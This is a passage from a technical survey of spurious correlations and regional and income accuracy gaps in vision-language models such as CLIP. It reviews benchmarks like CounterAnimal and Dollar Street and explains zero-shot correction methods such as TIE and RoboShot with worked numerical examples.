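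An unfamiliar type of image also lowers accuracy in every group. The survey *Vision-Language Modeling Meets Remote Sensing* (2025) attributes the limited zero-shot accuracy of vision-language models on satellite images to the difference between those images and web images. In *A Recipe for Improving Remote Sensing VLM Zero Shot Generalization* (2025), further training on satellite and aerial images raised one model's average accuracy on FMoW from 37.6% to 47.2%. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report that uncorrected CLIP has an accuracy of 26% on average and 18% in its worst region. Even if a correction raised the worst region to the average, CLIP would still be wrong there about three times in four.

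Differences in class mix can also affect the accuracy gap between regions. A bad class name for houses would lower accuracy more in Africa, where more of the images show houses, so the evaluator should also check accuracy using the same class mix for every region.

A single vector per class can also fit some members of the class better than others. Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP recognised 97.3% of typical pears but only 45.2% of peeled ones and 30.3% of puréed ones, and 84.5% of typical foxes but 52.0% of Arctic foxes. Accuracy could likewise be lower for a region's houses or stoves if they look unlike the typical example. Rewording the prompt can help diagnose the problem. A similar gain in every region suggests that the original class name was poor, while a gain in only one suggests that it fitted that region's examples badly.

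### CounterAnimal: familiar animals in unusual places

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the CounterAnimal dataset to isolate the effect of the background, and describe it in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. For each of many ImageNet animals, they collected 300 to 800 recent photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They removed unclear photographs, then labelled the backgrounds by hand with 14 categories such as snow, grass, water and sky.

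They then tested one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the 400 million image-text pairs of LAION-400M, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" or common group, and the one with the lowest became the "hard" or uncommon group. The resulting dataset has 45 animals, with 7,174 photographs in the easy groups and 5,926 in the hard ones. The model chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it can make many more kinds of mistake than on Waterbirds.

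For "ice bear", ImageNet's name for the polar bear, accuracy was 97.62% on snow and 70.91% on grass. Accuracy for vultures was 87.76% against the sky and 41.84% in trees. For dung beetles, it was 56.92% on earth and 17.02% on a person's hand, so worst-group accuracy over the 90 animal-background groups is at most 17.02%.

Other models also did worse on the uncommon backgrounds.

| Model | Training data | Common | Uncommon | Drop in points |
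|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/16, ordinary training | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

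Larger models generally had smaller drops. Five times as much LAION data made little difference, but DataComp-1B, a more strictly filtered set of about a billion pairs, cut the drop for ViT-L/14 to 9.4 points.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also prove, for a simplified two-class case, that CLIP's training can produce this reliance on backgrounds. The class is $y=\pm1$ and the background is $a=\pm1$, and the two agree in nearly all training pairs. The object feature has mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, while the background feature has mean $\mu a$ and standard deviation $s$. As the share of agreeing pairs approaches 1, accuracy on images with a mismatched background is at most about $\Phi(\kappa)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and

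$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma^2+2-2\mu}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2+(2\mu-1)^2s^2}}.$$

With $\sigma=1$, $s=0.5$ and $\mu=2$, $\kappa$ is −0.4, so accuracy on mismatched images is at most about 34%. A companion formula gives at least 98% accuracy on matched images. The theorem requires $\mu\ge(\sigma^2+2)/2$, or 1.5 in this example. It therefore covers backgrounds that dominate the image and nearly determine the class, which describes world regions poorly.

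### How much of the CounterAnimal gap comes from the background

Choosing the groups by one model's accuracy exaggerates that model's drop. CounterAnimal averages about 146 photographs per group. Two groups of that size, each with a true accuracy of 70%, would differ by chance by more than five points about 35% of the time. Accuracy dropped 30.2 points for the model used to choose the groups, compared with 24.2 and 23.5 for two ViT-B/32 models trained on other data. The other two models' drops are still large, so chance explains only a small part of the gap between groups.

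The selection also makes the comparison with ImageNet-trained models unfair. The backgrounds were chosen because they were hard for CLIP, and the ImageNet models had trained on labelled photographs of the same animals. So the ImageNet models' smaller drops don't show that ordinary training is more robust in general.

A more serious objection is that the photographs in the uncommon groups may be harder, because animals in unusual places could be further away or in awkward poses. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by cutting out each animal, placing it on plain grey and enlarging it. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the drop shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained without any background. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) found a smaller change with another CLIP model, from 15.5 points for whole photographs to 13.2 for the animal alone.

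These experiments also have weaknesses. Rubinstein and colleagues used the true label to choose among the cut-outs, although choosing without it left a similar drop of 8.8 points. Backgrounds also carry information. With the animal removed, the model in *Bringing the Context Back* still scored 70.2% on the common group and 53.0% on the uncommon one, but the animal's outline may have remained visible, which would make those scores too high. Together, the two papers put the background's direct contribution at roughly two to seven points out of 15.

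*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) uses a cleaner design. It generates the same range of backgrounds, including water, snow, forest, desert and indoor scenes, for each of 33 ImageNet classes, so the unusual settings no longer contain different animals from the common ones.

### ImageNet-W: a watermark that means "carton"

Some spurious attributes affect only one class out of a thousand. Many ImageNet training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently from carton factories, but none of the validation photographs of cartons do. ImageNet-W, a test set from 2023, adds a similar transparent watermark to the centre of every validation image.

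The watermark raised CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy on cartons by 12 points. It raised accuracy by 16 points for a larger CLIP model, ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B, and by 40 points for an ordinary ResNet-50. LAION also contains watermarked cartons, so training on more web images doesn't necessarily remove the association between watermarks and cartons.

Average accuracy would hide this effect, because a 12-point gain on one of 1,000 classes raises the average by only 0.012 points. Each class has only 50 validation images, so the gain for CLIP ViT-L/14 amounts to six more carton images classified correctly. That is weak evidence on its own, although the other models changed in the same direction.

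The watermark also lowered CLIP ViT-L/14's overall accuracy by 4.4 points. The model's average predicted probability of "carton" rose by only 0.01 points, so few of the new errors can have been "carton" predictions. The watermark probably just made the pictures harder to recognise. For the ResNet-50, overall accuracy fell by 26.7 points and the average probability of "carton" rose by 7.6 points, so the false association hurt accuracy more.

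### Model size and training data across 194 models

Larger models do better on CounterAnimal, but the July 2026 study by Sarridis and colleagues found almost no link between model size and WGA on UrbanCars. Training-set size was a more consistent predictor, as these rank correlations show.

| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
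| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Newer models tend to be larger and to use more data, so these correlations mix several causes. The study therefore also made 26 comparisons between models that differ only in size. On ImageNet, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on average and did better in 25 comparisons. On CelebA, its WGA was 0.6 points lower on average, though it was higher in ten comparisons. On UrbanCars, its WGA was 4.2 points lower on average, though it was higher in 12.

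The UrbanCars average is a poor guide to choosing between particular models. The 26 comparisons are all the possible pairs within 11 groups of models, so the same models recur. Some of the changes are also very large: one SigLIP 2 model scored 82.4%, the next size up 34.4% and the largest 50.4%. On this benchmark, size doesn't reliably predict the score, but these results don't establish that larger models are generally worse.

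Three models trained on LAION-2B appear in both studies, and their ranking depends on the benchmark. The drop on CounterAnimal was 16.0 points for ViT-L/14, 12.6 for ViT-H/14 and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14. WGA on UrbanCars was 72.8%, 48.8% and 78.4%, respectively. ViT-H/14 therefore did better than ViT-L/14 on CounterAnimal but 24 points worse on UrbanCars.

When the background and the accompanying object in an UrbanCars image both match the type of car, model size correlates with accuracy at 0.52. When both conflict with it, that correlation drops to 0.16, while the correlation between training-set size and accuracy stays at about 0.5. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context suggests the right class.

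The study also attributes a gain of about 25 points to data curation. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated set, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered set of similar size. But the models trained on the two sets also differ in architecture, and another comparison in the study shows no gain on UrbanCars. Models trained on DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B, which are filtered and unfiltered versions of the same source, both averaged 62.0%. On CelebA, however, the filtered set did better, with 81.1% compared with 52.7%. The CounterAnimal comparison is better evidence that filtering helps, because it keeps the architecture fixed.

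CelebA and UrbanCars have only two classes each, so applying the study's results to 62 land-use classes is an extrapolation. A sensible use of the study is to shortlist several models, including smaller ones trained on well-filtered data, and then measure each model's accuracy on the groups that matter.

### Current models by region and income

*DataComp* (2023) includes one of the few large test suites that report worst-group scores with many classes. It scores FMoW by worst region on the 22,108 later test images, GeoDE by worst region, and Dollar Street by top-5 accuracy in the worst income group. For datasets not previously used for zero-shot testing, the suite uses templates from similar datasets, so its scores may understate a model's best performance.

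Papers on newer satellite models usually report only an average. Hachnochi and colleagues, at Google Research, collected these zero-shot results on FMoW.

| Model | Specialised for satellite or aerial images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SkyScript | Yes | 28.0% |
| MaMMUT | No | 37.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | No | 41.3% |
| RS-MaMMUT | Yes | 47.2% |
| RS-SigLIP2 | Yes | 48.1% |
| RS-SigLIP2MR | Yes | 50.6% |

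The best specialised model leads SigLIP 2 by 9.4 points. About 12% of the later FMoW-WILDS test images are from Africa, so on that mix, a gain of about 10.6 points across the rest of the world could raise the average this much with no gain in Africa. The table has no scores by region or year, so we can't tell whether that happened. The baseline figures also come from different papers, possibly with different class names.

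Whether a model is actually zero-shot also needs checking. Hacheme, Tadesse and colleagues (2025) warn in *GeoVision Labeler* that some satellite tools described as zero-shot rely on task-specific pretraining. Hachnochi and colleagues give the example of RemoteCLIP, which scores 91.3% on AID, a set of aerial scenes, but had trained on images from that set.

In *SigLIP 2* (2025), one of the larger models scored 55.2% on the household objects in Dollar Street, compared with 52.1% for its predecessor. The largest accuracy gap between income levels shrank only slightly. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), five versions of a baseline model had error rates between 67% and 71% for homes with monthly incomes up to $200, and between 34% and 41% for homes above $1,998. *STAMP* (2026) found that better models raised accuracy at every income level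 but gained more percentage points for richer households.

The measured accuracy gap between income groups depends on which version of Dollar Street a paper uses. The full collection covers monthly incomes from about $27 to $19,671, according to *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), while the 1,600 images in *STAMP* cover $210 to $1,841. The narrower range leaves out the poorest and richest homes, so it probably understates the gap.

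On GeoDE, the same SigLIP 2 model averages 94.9%, which leaves little room for a large regional gap over all classes, but accuracy on single classes can still vary by region. The *GeoDE* paper compared CLIP's regional accuracies for each object with those from 500 random divisions of the images into six groups. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in at least one region fell outside the 95% range from the random divisions. If each region had a 5% chance of falling outside, chance alone would produce about 11 such objects, so most of the variation is real.

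### Testing multimodal assistants

General assistants such as GPT-4o answer questions about an image in words instead of comparing embeddings. The evaluator has to list the class names in the question, which is awkward when there are many. For CounterAnimal, Wang, Lin and colleagues gave two early assistants only the 20 most confusable classes. LLaVA-1.5 scored 40.1% on common backgrounds and 30.1% on uncommon ones. Its accuracy dropped less than CLIP ViT-L/14's, but CLIP did much better even on the uncommon backgrounds.

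Most regional scores for assistants measure how well they guess where a photograph was taken. *GeoBiaset* (2026) cites one such benchmark, EarthWhere, with gaps of up to 42% between the best and worst regions. A model can fail to locate a photograph taken in Africa and still recognise the school in it, so these gaps don't measure regional differences in classification accuracy.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious correlations in ordinary questions about images, starting from 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly due to a spurious feature, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those. In one example, an umbrella might lead a model to answer "rainy" even though the sun is visibly shining.

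For each accepted question, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The team kept a question if the accuracy of at least one of three assistants differed by at least 30 points between the two sets. That left 124 questions, each with its original photograph and ten misleading synthetic pictures.

On the original photographs, all 15 assistants in the test scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, and the best reached 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on the originals because the benchmark consists of its own mistakes. The synthetic pictures are a fairer test, and scores on them ranged from 23.4% to 51.5%.

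The 30-point rule is also unreliable with only ten pictures per set. If an assistant's true accuracy were 50% in both sets, chance would produce such a difference about 13% of the time. With three independent assistants, at least one would show it about 35% of the time. Some of the 124 questions may therefore be hard for other reasons. The assistants, which include o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current assistants would perform.

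Adding a warning about spurious features to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original photographs from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered it on ordinary questions from 80.5% to 78.6%. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on the synthetic pictures raised its accuracy on unseen spurious correlations from 35.2% to 78.4% but caused a larger drop on ordinary questions, from 81.2% to 67.2%.

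## Correcting zero-shot predictions without retraining

A zero-shot prediction depends on the class-prompt embeddings, the image embedding and the scores that compare them. A zero-shot correction changes one of these without changing the model's weights. The main methods differ in which one they change and in what information they need from the user.

| Method | What it changes | What the user supplies |
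|---|---|---|
| Group Prompt | Text | Names of the attribute values |
| Ideal words | Text | Names of the attribute values |
| PerceptionCLIP | Text, chosen for each image | Names of the attribute values |
| Orth-Cali | Text | Names of the attribute values |
| SAGE | Text, chosen for each image | A list of prompt templates |
| RoboShot | Image | A language model's answers about the classes |
| TIE | Image | Attribute names, sample images and the attribute label of every image |
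| TIE* | Image | Attribute names and sample images without labels |
| DAT | Scores | Attribute names, and reference images with class and attribute labels |
| DAT* | Scores | Attribute names, and reference images with class labels |

In an invented example, a satellite image shows a school in Africa, and the model must choose between "school", "house" and "hospital". The plain prompts score 0.24, 0.25 and 0.20, so the model wrongly answers "house".

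### Naming the attribute in the prompt

Group Prompt, the simplest correction, uses one prompt for every pair of class and attribute value, such as "a satellite image of a school over Africa". On FMoW-WILDS that makes 310 prompts. Write $h$ for the image embedding and $w_{k,a}$ for the embedding of the prompt with class $k$ and attribute value $a$. The class in the highest-scoring prompt wins:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\ \max_a\ \langle h,w_{k,a}\rangle.$$

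The plain "house" prompt may score well partly because the model associates African scenery with houses. If every prompt mentions Africa, the scenery can raise the score for "school" too. With two regions, the invented image might score as follows.

| Prompt | School | House | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class only | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Class "over Africa" | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Class "over Europe" | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
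| Mean of the two regional scores | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.210 |

The highest regional score is 0.28, so Group Prompt correctly answers "school".

Ideal words uses the last row instead. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, approximate the embedding of each combined prompt by a sum:

$$w_{k,a}\approx u_0+u_k+u_a.$$

Here $u_0$ is the mean of all the prompt embeddings. The class vector $u_k$ is the mean over the prompts for class $k$, minus $u_0$, and the attribute vector $u_a$ is the mean over the prompts with attribute value $a$, minus $u_0$. These vectors give the closest approximation of this form. They are called "ideal words" because they act like words but don't correspond to any actual text.

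To classify an image, the method drops $u_a$ and compares the image with the class vectors. This gives the same prediction as averaging each class's prompts over the attribute values, because $u_0$ adds the same amount to every class's score. For the invented image, "school" scores higher, 0.250 to 0.235.

A text embedding is exactly the sum of a class vector and an attribute vector only if class and attribute are independent given the image under the model's probabilities. The model exponentiates scores to get probabilities, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so an additive embedding gives separate factors for class and attribute. This independence often fails in language. In an example from Trager and colleagues, "green house" can mean more than a house that is green, so no single vector for "green" works for both houses and bikes.

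PerceptionCLIP, from An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, first infers the attribute and then classifies the image as if that attribute were known. Write $S(k,a;x)$ for the similarity between image $x$ and the prompt for class $k$ with attribute value $a$, averaging the text embeddings if the attribute has several descriptions. The method has two steps:

1. Estimate the probability of each attribute value and choose the most likely one, $\hat a$:

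$$p(a\mid x)\approx\frac{\sum_k e^{S(k,a;x)}}{\sum_{a'}\sum_k e^{S(k,a';x)}}.$$

2. Choose the class with the highest $S(k,\hat a;x)$.

A variant of the first step uses prompts that don't name a class, such as "a photo of an object, upside-down". For the invented image, the prompts for Africa all score higher than those for Europe, so the method infers Africa and then predicts "school".

An and colleagues assume that class and attribute are causally independent. For example, an animal's species is independent of whether someone turns the photograph upside down. World regions fit this assumption less well, because a region influences what people build there.

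These three methods often give the same answer. If the classes rank in the same order regardless of which region the prompt names, all three methods choose the top class, ignoring any rescaling of the averaged embeddings. Group Prompt and PerceptionCLIP also agree when they use the same prompts and the inferred attribute is the one in the highest-scoring prompt. The methods differ when a particular combination of class and region has an unusual score. If "a house over Africa" scored 0.29 instead of 0.27, Group Prompt and PerceptionCLIP would both answer "house", but the mean for "house" would rise only to 0.245, so Ideal words would still answer "school".

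The evidence on whether naming the attribute helps is mixed. An and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs in 13 ways, such as flipping, blurring or adding fog, and then described the change in the prompt. The correct description raised accuracy by 1.16 points on average, and the model's own guess at the change raised it by 1.17. But a wrong description also raised it by 0.57 points and a string of random characters by 0.64, so about half of the gain came from adding any text.

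*Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) tested two image tasks and two language tasks. Asking for the class and the attribute together changed worst-group accuracy by between −5.0 and +0.9 points. The models were much better at identifying the attribute alone, with worst-group accuracies between 87% and 95%. These results support the first step of PerceptionCLIP more than the second. They also support other methods that infer the attribute, although none of the four tasks used world region.

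### Removing attribute directions from the text

Orth-Cali changes the class embeddings. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) first measured how similar class prompts are to attribute prompts. On Waterbirds, the "landbird" prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the land prompt and 0.66 with the water prompt. The "waterbird" prompt had a similarity of 0.65 with land and 0.70 with water. Each class embedding is therefore biased towards the class's usual background before the model processes any image.

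The simplest remedy is orthogonal projection, which removes the part of each class embedding that lies along the attribute embeddings. If the columns of a matrix $A$ are the embeddings of the attribute prompts, the projection is

$$P_0=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top,$$

and the corrected class embedding is $P_0w_k$. With a single attribute embedding $v$ of length one, the new score is

$$\langle h,P_0w_k\rangle=\langle h,w_k\rangle-\langle h,v\rangle\langle v,w_k\rangle.$$

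A class's score falls more if its prompt is closer to the attribute prompt. Suppose the invented image has a similarity of 0.20 with the prompt "over Africa", and the "school", "house" and "hospital" prompts have similarities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.62 with that prompt. The "school" score becomes 0.24 − 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.120. "House" falls to 0.110 and "hospital" to 0.076, so the prediction is "school".

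A few prompts may describe an attribute poorly, in which case the projection removes the wrong directions. Chuang and colleagues therefore add pairs of prompts that should mean the same once the attribute is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the embeddings of such a pair and $\mathcal S$ is the set of pairs, they look for the matrix $P$ that minimises

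$$\lVert P-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal S}\lVert Pz_i-Pz_j\rVert^2.$$

The first term keeps $P$ close to the simple projection, and the second brings the two members of each pair together. The setting $\lambda$ controls the balance. Write $C$ for the sum of the matrices $(z_i-z_j)(z_i-z_j)^\top$ over all pairs. The solution needs no training:

$$P^*=P_0\left(I+\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal S|}\,C\right)^{-1}.$$

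The inverse matrix shrinks the directions in which the pairs differ and leaves other directions unchanged. If $C$ has an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\sigma^2$, the matrix multiplies the component along that eigenvector by $1/(1+\lambda\sigma^2/|\mathcal S|)$. For example, when $\lambda\sigma^2/|\mathcal S|$ is 4, a fifth of the component remains. With $\lambda=0$, the method is simple projection.

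On CelebA with CLIP ViT-L/14, Chuang and colleagues report that calibration raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% with no correction to 76.1%, while simple projection lowered it to 71.1%.

FMoW-WILDS has five regions, which give ten pairs for each class, or 620 in all. The method assumes that changing the region in a prompt moves the prompt's embedding in similar directions for every class, and that these directions also capture the region's effect on images.

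### Choosing the prompt that separates the classes

SAGE needs no information about the attribute. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, start from 80 general templates, such as "a photo of a landbird" with the class name left open. For each image, the method scores every class with every template. Write $w_k^j$ for the embedding of class $k$ in template $j$, scaled to length one like the image embedding. The template's separation score is the difference between its highest and lowest class scores:

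$$\sigma_j(x)=\max_k\langle h,w_k^j\rangle-\min_k\langle h,w_k^j\rangle.$$

The method keeps the templates with the largest separation and averages their class scores. By default it keeps only one template, which can differ from image to image.

This approach assumes that the more widely a template separates the classes, the less it relies on spurious attributes. Ye and colleagues support this assumption with an analysis of two classes, in which a spurious attribute pulls the image towards the wrong class. They argue that this pull makes the two class probabilities nearly equal, so a wide separation indicates a good template. However, their theorem assumes that the true class has a probability close to zero, which would give a wide separation in favour of the wrong class.

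The experimental support is stronger. On CelebA, the separation score correlated positively with a template's worst-group accuracy for all five models. Worst-group accuracy averaged 80.6% with the chosen templates, 74.9% with random ones and 73.2% with all 80 templates together.

CelebA has only two classes, so the separation score equals the top class's lead over the other class. With more classes, it depends on the lowest-scoring class instead of the runner-up. Suppose one template gives the invented image scores of 0.24, 0.25 and 0.20, and another gives 0.27, 0.26 and 0.23. The first has the larger separation, 0.05 against 0.04, so SAGE would choose it and predict "house". The score for "hospital" determines which template is chosen, even though "hospital" scores well below the other two classes under both templates.

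### Removing directions from the image

*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) presents RoboShot, which applies projection to the image embedding and uses a language model to identify which directions to remove. Given the question "What are the biased/spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds?", the model might answer "water background" and "land background". Subtracting the embedding of one phrase from that of the other cancels much of what the phrases have in common and gives a harmful direction $v$. A second question, about the true characteristics of the classes, gives a helpful direction $u$ in the same way, for example from "short beak" and "long beak".

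The method first makes the harmful directions perpendicular to one another, and does the same for the helpful ones. It then removes each harmful direction from the image embedding and doubles the component along each helpful direction:

$$h\leftarrow h-\frac{\langle h,v\rangle}{\langle v,v\rangle}v,\qquad h\leftarrow h+\frac{\langle h,u\rangle}{\langle u,u\rangle}u.$$

It also rescales the embedding to length one after each removal, but this multiplies all class scores by the same factor, so it can't change the prediction.

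The removal step is closely related to the projection in the previous method. For any projection matrix $P$ of this kind, $\langle Ph,w_k\rangle=\langle h,Pw_k\rangle$, so removing a direction from the image gives the same scores as removing it from the class prompts. The equality fails if the user rescales the class embeddings afterwards. With the direction "over Africa", the invented image would again score 0.120, 0.110 and 0.076. RoboShot differs from the previous method in how it finds the directions and in that it also strengthens the helpful ones.

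The directions don't have to be perfect for the correction to work. In an example from Adila and colleagues, an image of a landbird over water has the embedding $0.7z_{\text{water}}+0.3z_{\text{landbird}}$, where each $z$ represents a pure concept. Its "waterbird" score is 0.1 and its "landbird" score is −0.1. The harmful direction, $0.9z_{\text{water}}+0.1z_{\text{landbird}}$, includes some of the landbird concept. Removing this direction leaves $-0.02z_{\text{water}}+0.22z_{\text{landbird}}$, which raises the "landbird" score to 0.14 and lowers the "waterbird" score to −0.14. Boosting the embedding along a similarly imperfect helpful direction then raises the landbird component to 0.43.

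Their theory extends this to random errors. Suppose there are $c$ independent concepts and the language model supplies $T$ directions. Each direction has a coefficient of $\gamma$ on the intended concept and random coefficients with variance $\sigma^2$ on the others. On average, the fraction of a harmful component that remains is at most

$$\frac{(c-1)+(T-1)}{\gamma^2}\sigma^2.$$

With 20 concepts, four directions, $\gamma=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, at most 22% of a harmful component remains. If the signs of the harmful components also meet a further condition, a helpful component grows by a factor of at least 1.84, compared with 2 for a perfect direction. These figures are averages over many possible sets of directions, so a single set can do worse.

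The method therefore assumes that the language model names the right attributes and that the text encoder turns them into useful directions. The choice of language model matters. On CelebA with CLIP ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy was 72.7% without correction. Directions from LLaMA raised it to 82.0%, those from ChatGPT to 80.5% and those from GPT-2 to 74.1%, but those from Flan-T5 lowered it to 68.2%. The questions also compare two classes at a time, so covering every pair of 62 classes would take 1,891 comparisons.

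### Moving the image by a fixed amount

TIE subtracts a fixed vector from all images with the same attribute value. This operation, called translation, moves the images together without changing the distances between them. Lu and colleagues derive it from a simple model with two classes, $y=\pm1$, and two attribute values, $a=\pm1$. The first coordinate of the image embedding represents the attribute and the second represents the object:

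$$h_{\text{attribute}}\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma_a^2),\qquad h_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_{\text{core}}^2).$$

All other coordinates are standard normal noise. If a linear classifier $w$ predicts class 1 for positive scores, its accuracy on the group with class $y$ and attribute $a$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{y\,w^\top\mu_{y,a}}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution, $\mu_{y,a}$ the group's mean embedding and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix.

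They then ask which vector $\delta_a$, added to every image with attribute $a$, gives the highest total accuracy over the four groups. Moving the images towards one class raises accuracy on that class and lowers it on the other. The total is highest when the two classes are equally far from the decision boundary, on opposite sides. The theorem gives

$$\delta_a^*=(-a,0,\ldots,0),$$

which cancels the average effect of the attribute.

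For example, suppose both variances are 1 and the classifier weights the attribute by 1 and the object by 0.5. Accuracy is 91% when attribute and class match and 33% when they don't. After the optimal translation, accuracy is 67% in all four groups.

The theorem supports the size of the correction better than its direction. Accuracy depends on $\delta_a$ only through $w^\top\delta_a$, so any vector with the same inner product with $w$ would give the same accuracy. The theorem also doesn't cover the 62-class case, where one vector per region would have to correct the differences between all 62 class scores at once.

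In practice, nobody knows which coordinates represent the attribute, so TIE uses text to find a direction:

1. Embed a prompt for each attribute value, such as "a photo with a water background" or, for FMoW, "over Africa", and scale the embedding to length one. Call it $v_a$.
2. Compute the average similarity between $v_a$ and the images with attribute $a$, $\lambda_a=\mathbb E[\langle h,v_a\rangle]$.
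3. Replace the embedding of each image that has attribute $a$ by $h-\lambda_av_a$, and classify it with the ordinary class prompts.

The corrected class score is

$$\langle h,w_k\rangle-\lambda_a\langle v_a,w_k\rangle.$$

The second term doesn't depend on the individual image, so TIE in effect applies a fixed penalty to each class in each region. On FMoW-WILDS this makes 310 penalties, all derived from five directions and five scales.

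### Translation compared with projection

Projection subtracts more from images that are more similar to the attribute prompt, while translation subtracts the same amount from every image in the region. Suppose African images have an average similarity of 0.18 with "over Africa". The table applies both methods to the invented school and to an African house whose similarity with that prompt is 0.30.

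| Image and correction | School | House | Hospital | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School, none | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0.200 | House |
| School, projection | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.076 | School |
| School, translation | 0.132 | 0.124 | 0.088 | School |
| House, none | 0.230 | 0.255 | 0.190 | House |
| House, projection | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.004 | School |
| House, translation | 0.122 | 0.129 | 0.078 | House |

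Both methods correct the first image, but projection introduces an error on the second. This can happen when the embedding of "over Africa" also encodes some of what houses look like, because projection then removes evidence for the correct class. Projection can do better on other images. If an image of a school had a similarity of 0.30 with "over Africa" and "house" scored 0.025 higher than "school", only projection would correct the error.

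Lu and colleagues use their Gaussian model to argue that projection is too sensitive to such errors in the direction. Suppose the attribute direction has weight 1 on the attribute and $\alpha$ on the object, so that a perfect direction has $\alpha=0$. With the classifier from the earlier example, the model gives these worst-group accuracies.

| Error in the direction, $\alpha$ | Projection | Translation |
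|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 65% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 63% |

Projection does better than translation when the direction is perfect, because it removes all variation in the attribute as well as its mean. But when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5, the classifier's own weight on the object, the part of the classifier that remains after projection points the wrong way, while translation changes little.

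The figures in the table come directly from the Gaussian model because the published formula for projection contains an error. The formula makes accuracy depend on the classifier's weight on the object even when the direction is perfect. In that case, only the object coordinate affects the prediction, so any positive weight gives the same accuracy. The main argument still holds, although projection can keep its lead for longer than Lu and colleagues suggest. They also compared the methods on Waterbirds with 36 pairs of background prompts, and TIE was less sensitive to the prompts' wording.

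The scale $\lambda_a$ relies on another assumption. In theory it should weight each class equally, but that would require class labels, so TIE takes a plain average over images. The two averages agree if the average similarity with the attribute prompt is the same for every class. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two Waterbirds classes, with p-values of 0.78 and 0.40 for two models, though this doesn't prove the averages are equal. In a region where most images show houses, $\lambda_a$ would mainly reflect houses. The average also requires a sample of images from the task, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues point out that the public code for TIE uses the training split.

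TIE needs the attribute label of every image it classifies. This is realistic for satellite images, which usually come with coordinates, but less so for photographs with different backgrounds. TIE* infers the label by choosing the attribute prompt most similar to the image:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\langle h,\phi_T(t_a)\rangle,$$

where $t_a$ is the prompt for attribute value $a$. It then applies the same translation with $\hat a$ in place of the true attribute, and also uses inferred labels to estimate the scales.

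A wrong guess about the attribute can make the prediction worse. Suppose TIE* labels the invented image of an African school as European. If "over Europe" has similarities of 0.66 with "school" and 0.62 with "house", and the scale is again 0.18, the scores become 0.121 for "school" and 0.138 for "house". The wrong class then leads by 0.017 instead of 0.010. Lu and colleagues suggest averaging several descriptions of each attribute value, or labelling the attribute for a few hundred images and training a small classifier to predict it.

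### Adjusting scores with reference images

Density-aware translation (DAT) rescales the scores. Despite its name, it doesn't move the image embeddings as TIE does, and it leaves the text embeddings unchanged too. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues observe that cosine similarity compares an image with a single text direction and doesn't account for how real images spread around it. Two images can therefore be equally similar to a prompt even though one lies among typical examples of the group and the other lies far from them.

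The method therefore collects $n$ reference images for each class-attribute pair. It picks them one at a time so that their average embedding stays as close as possible to the average of all available images in the group. For a new image, it finds the $q$ nearest references in each group and computes the simplified local outlier factor, a measure of how isolated the image is:

$$D_{k,a}(h)=\frac1q\sum_{o\in N_q(h)}\frac{d_q(h)}{d_q(o)}.$$

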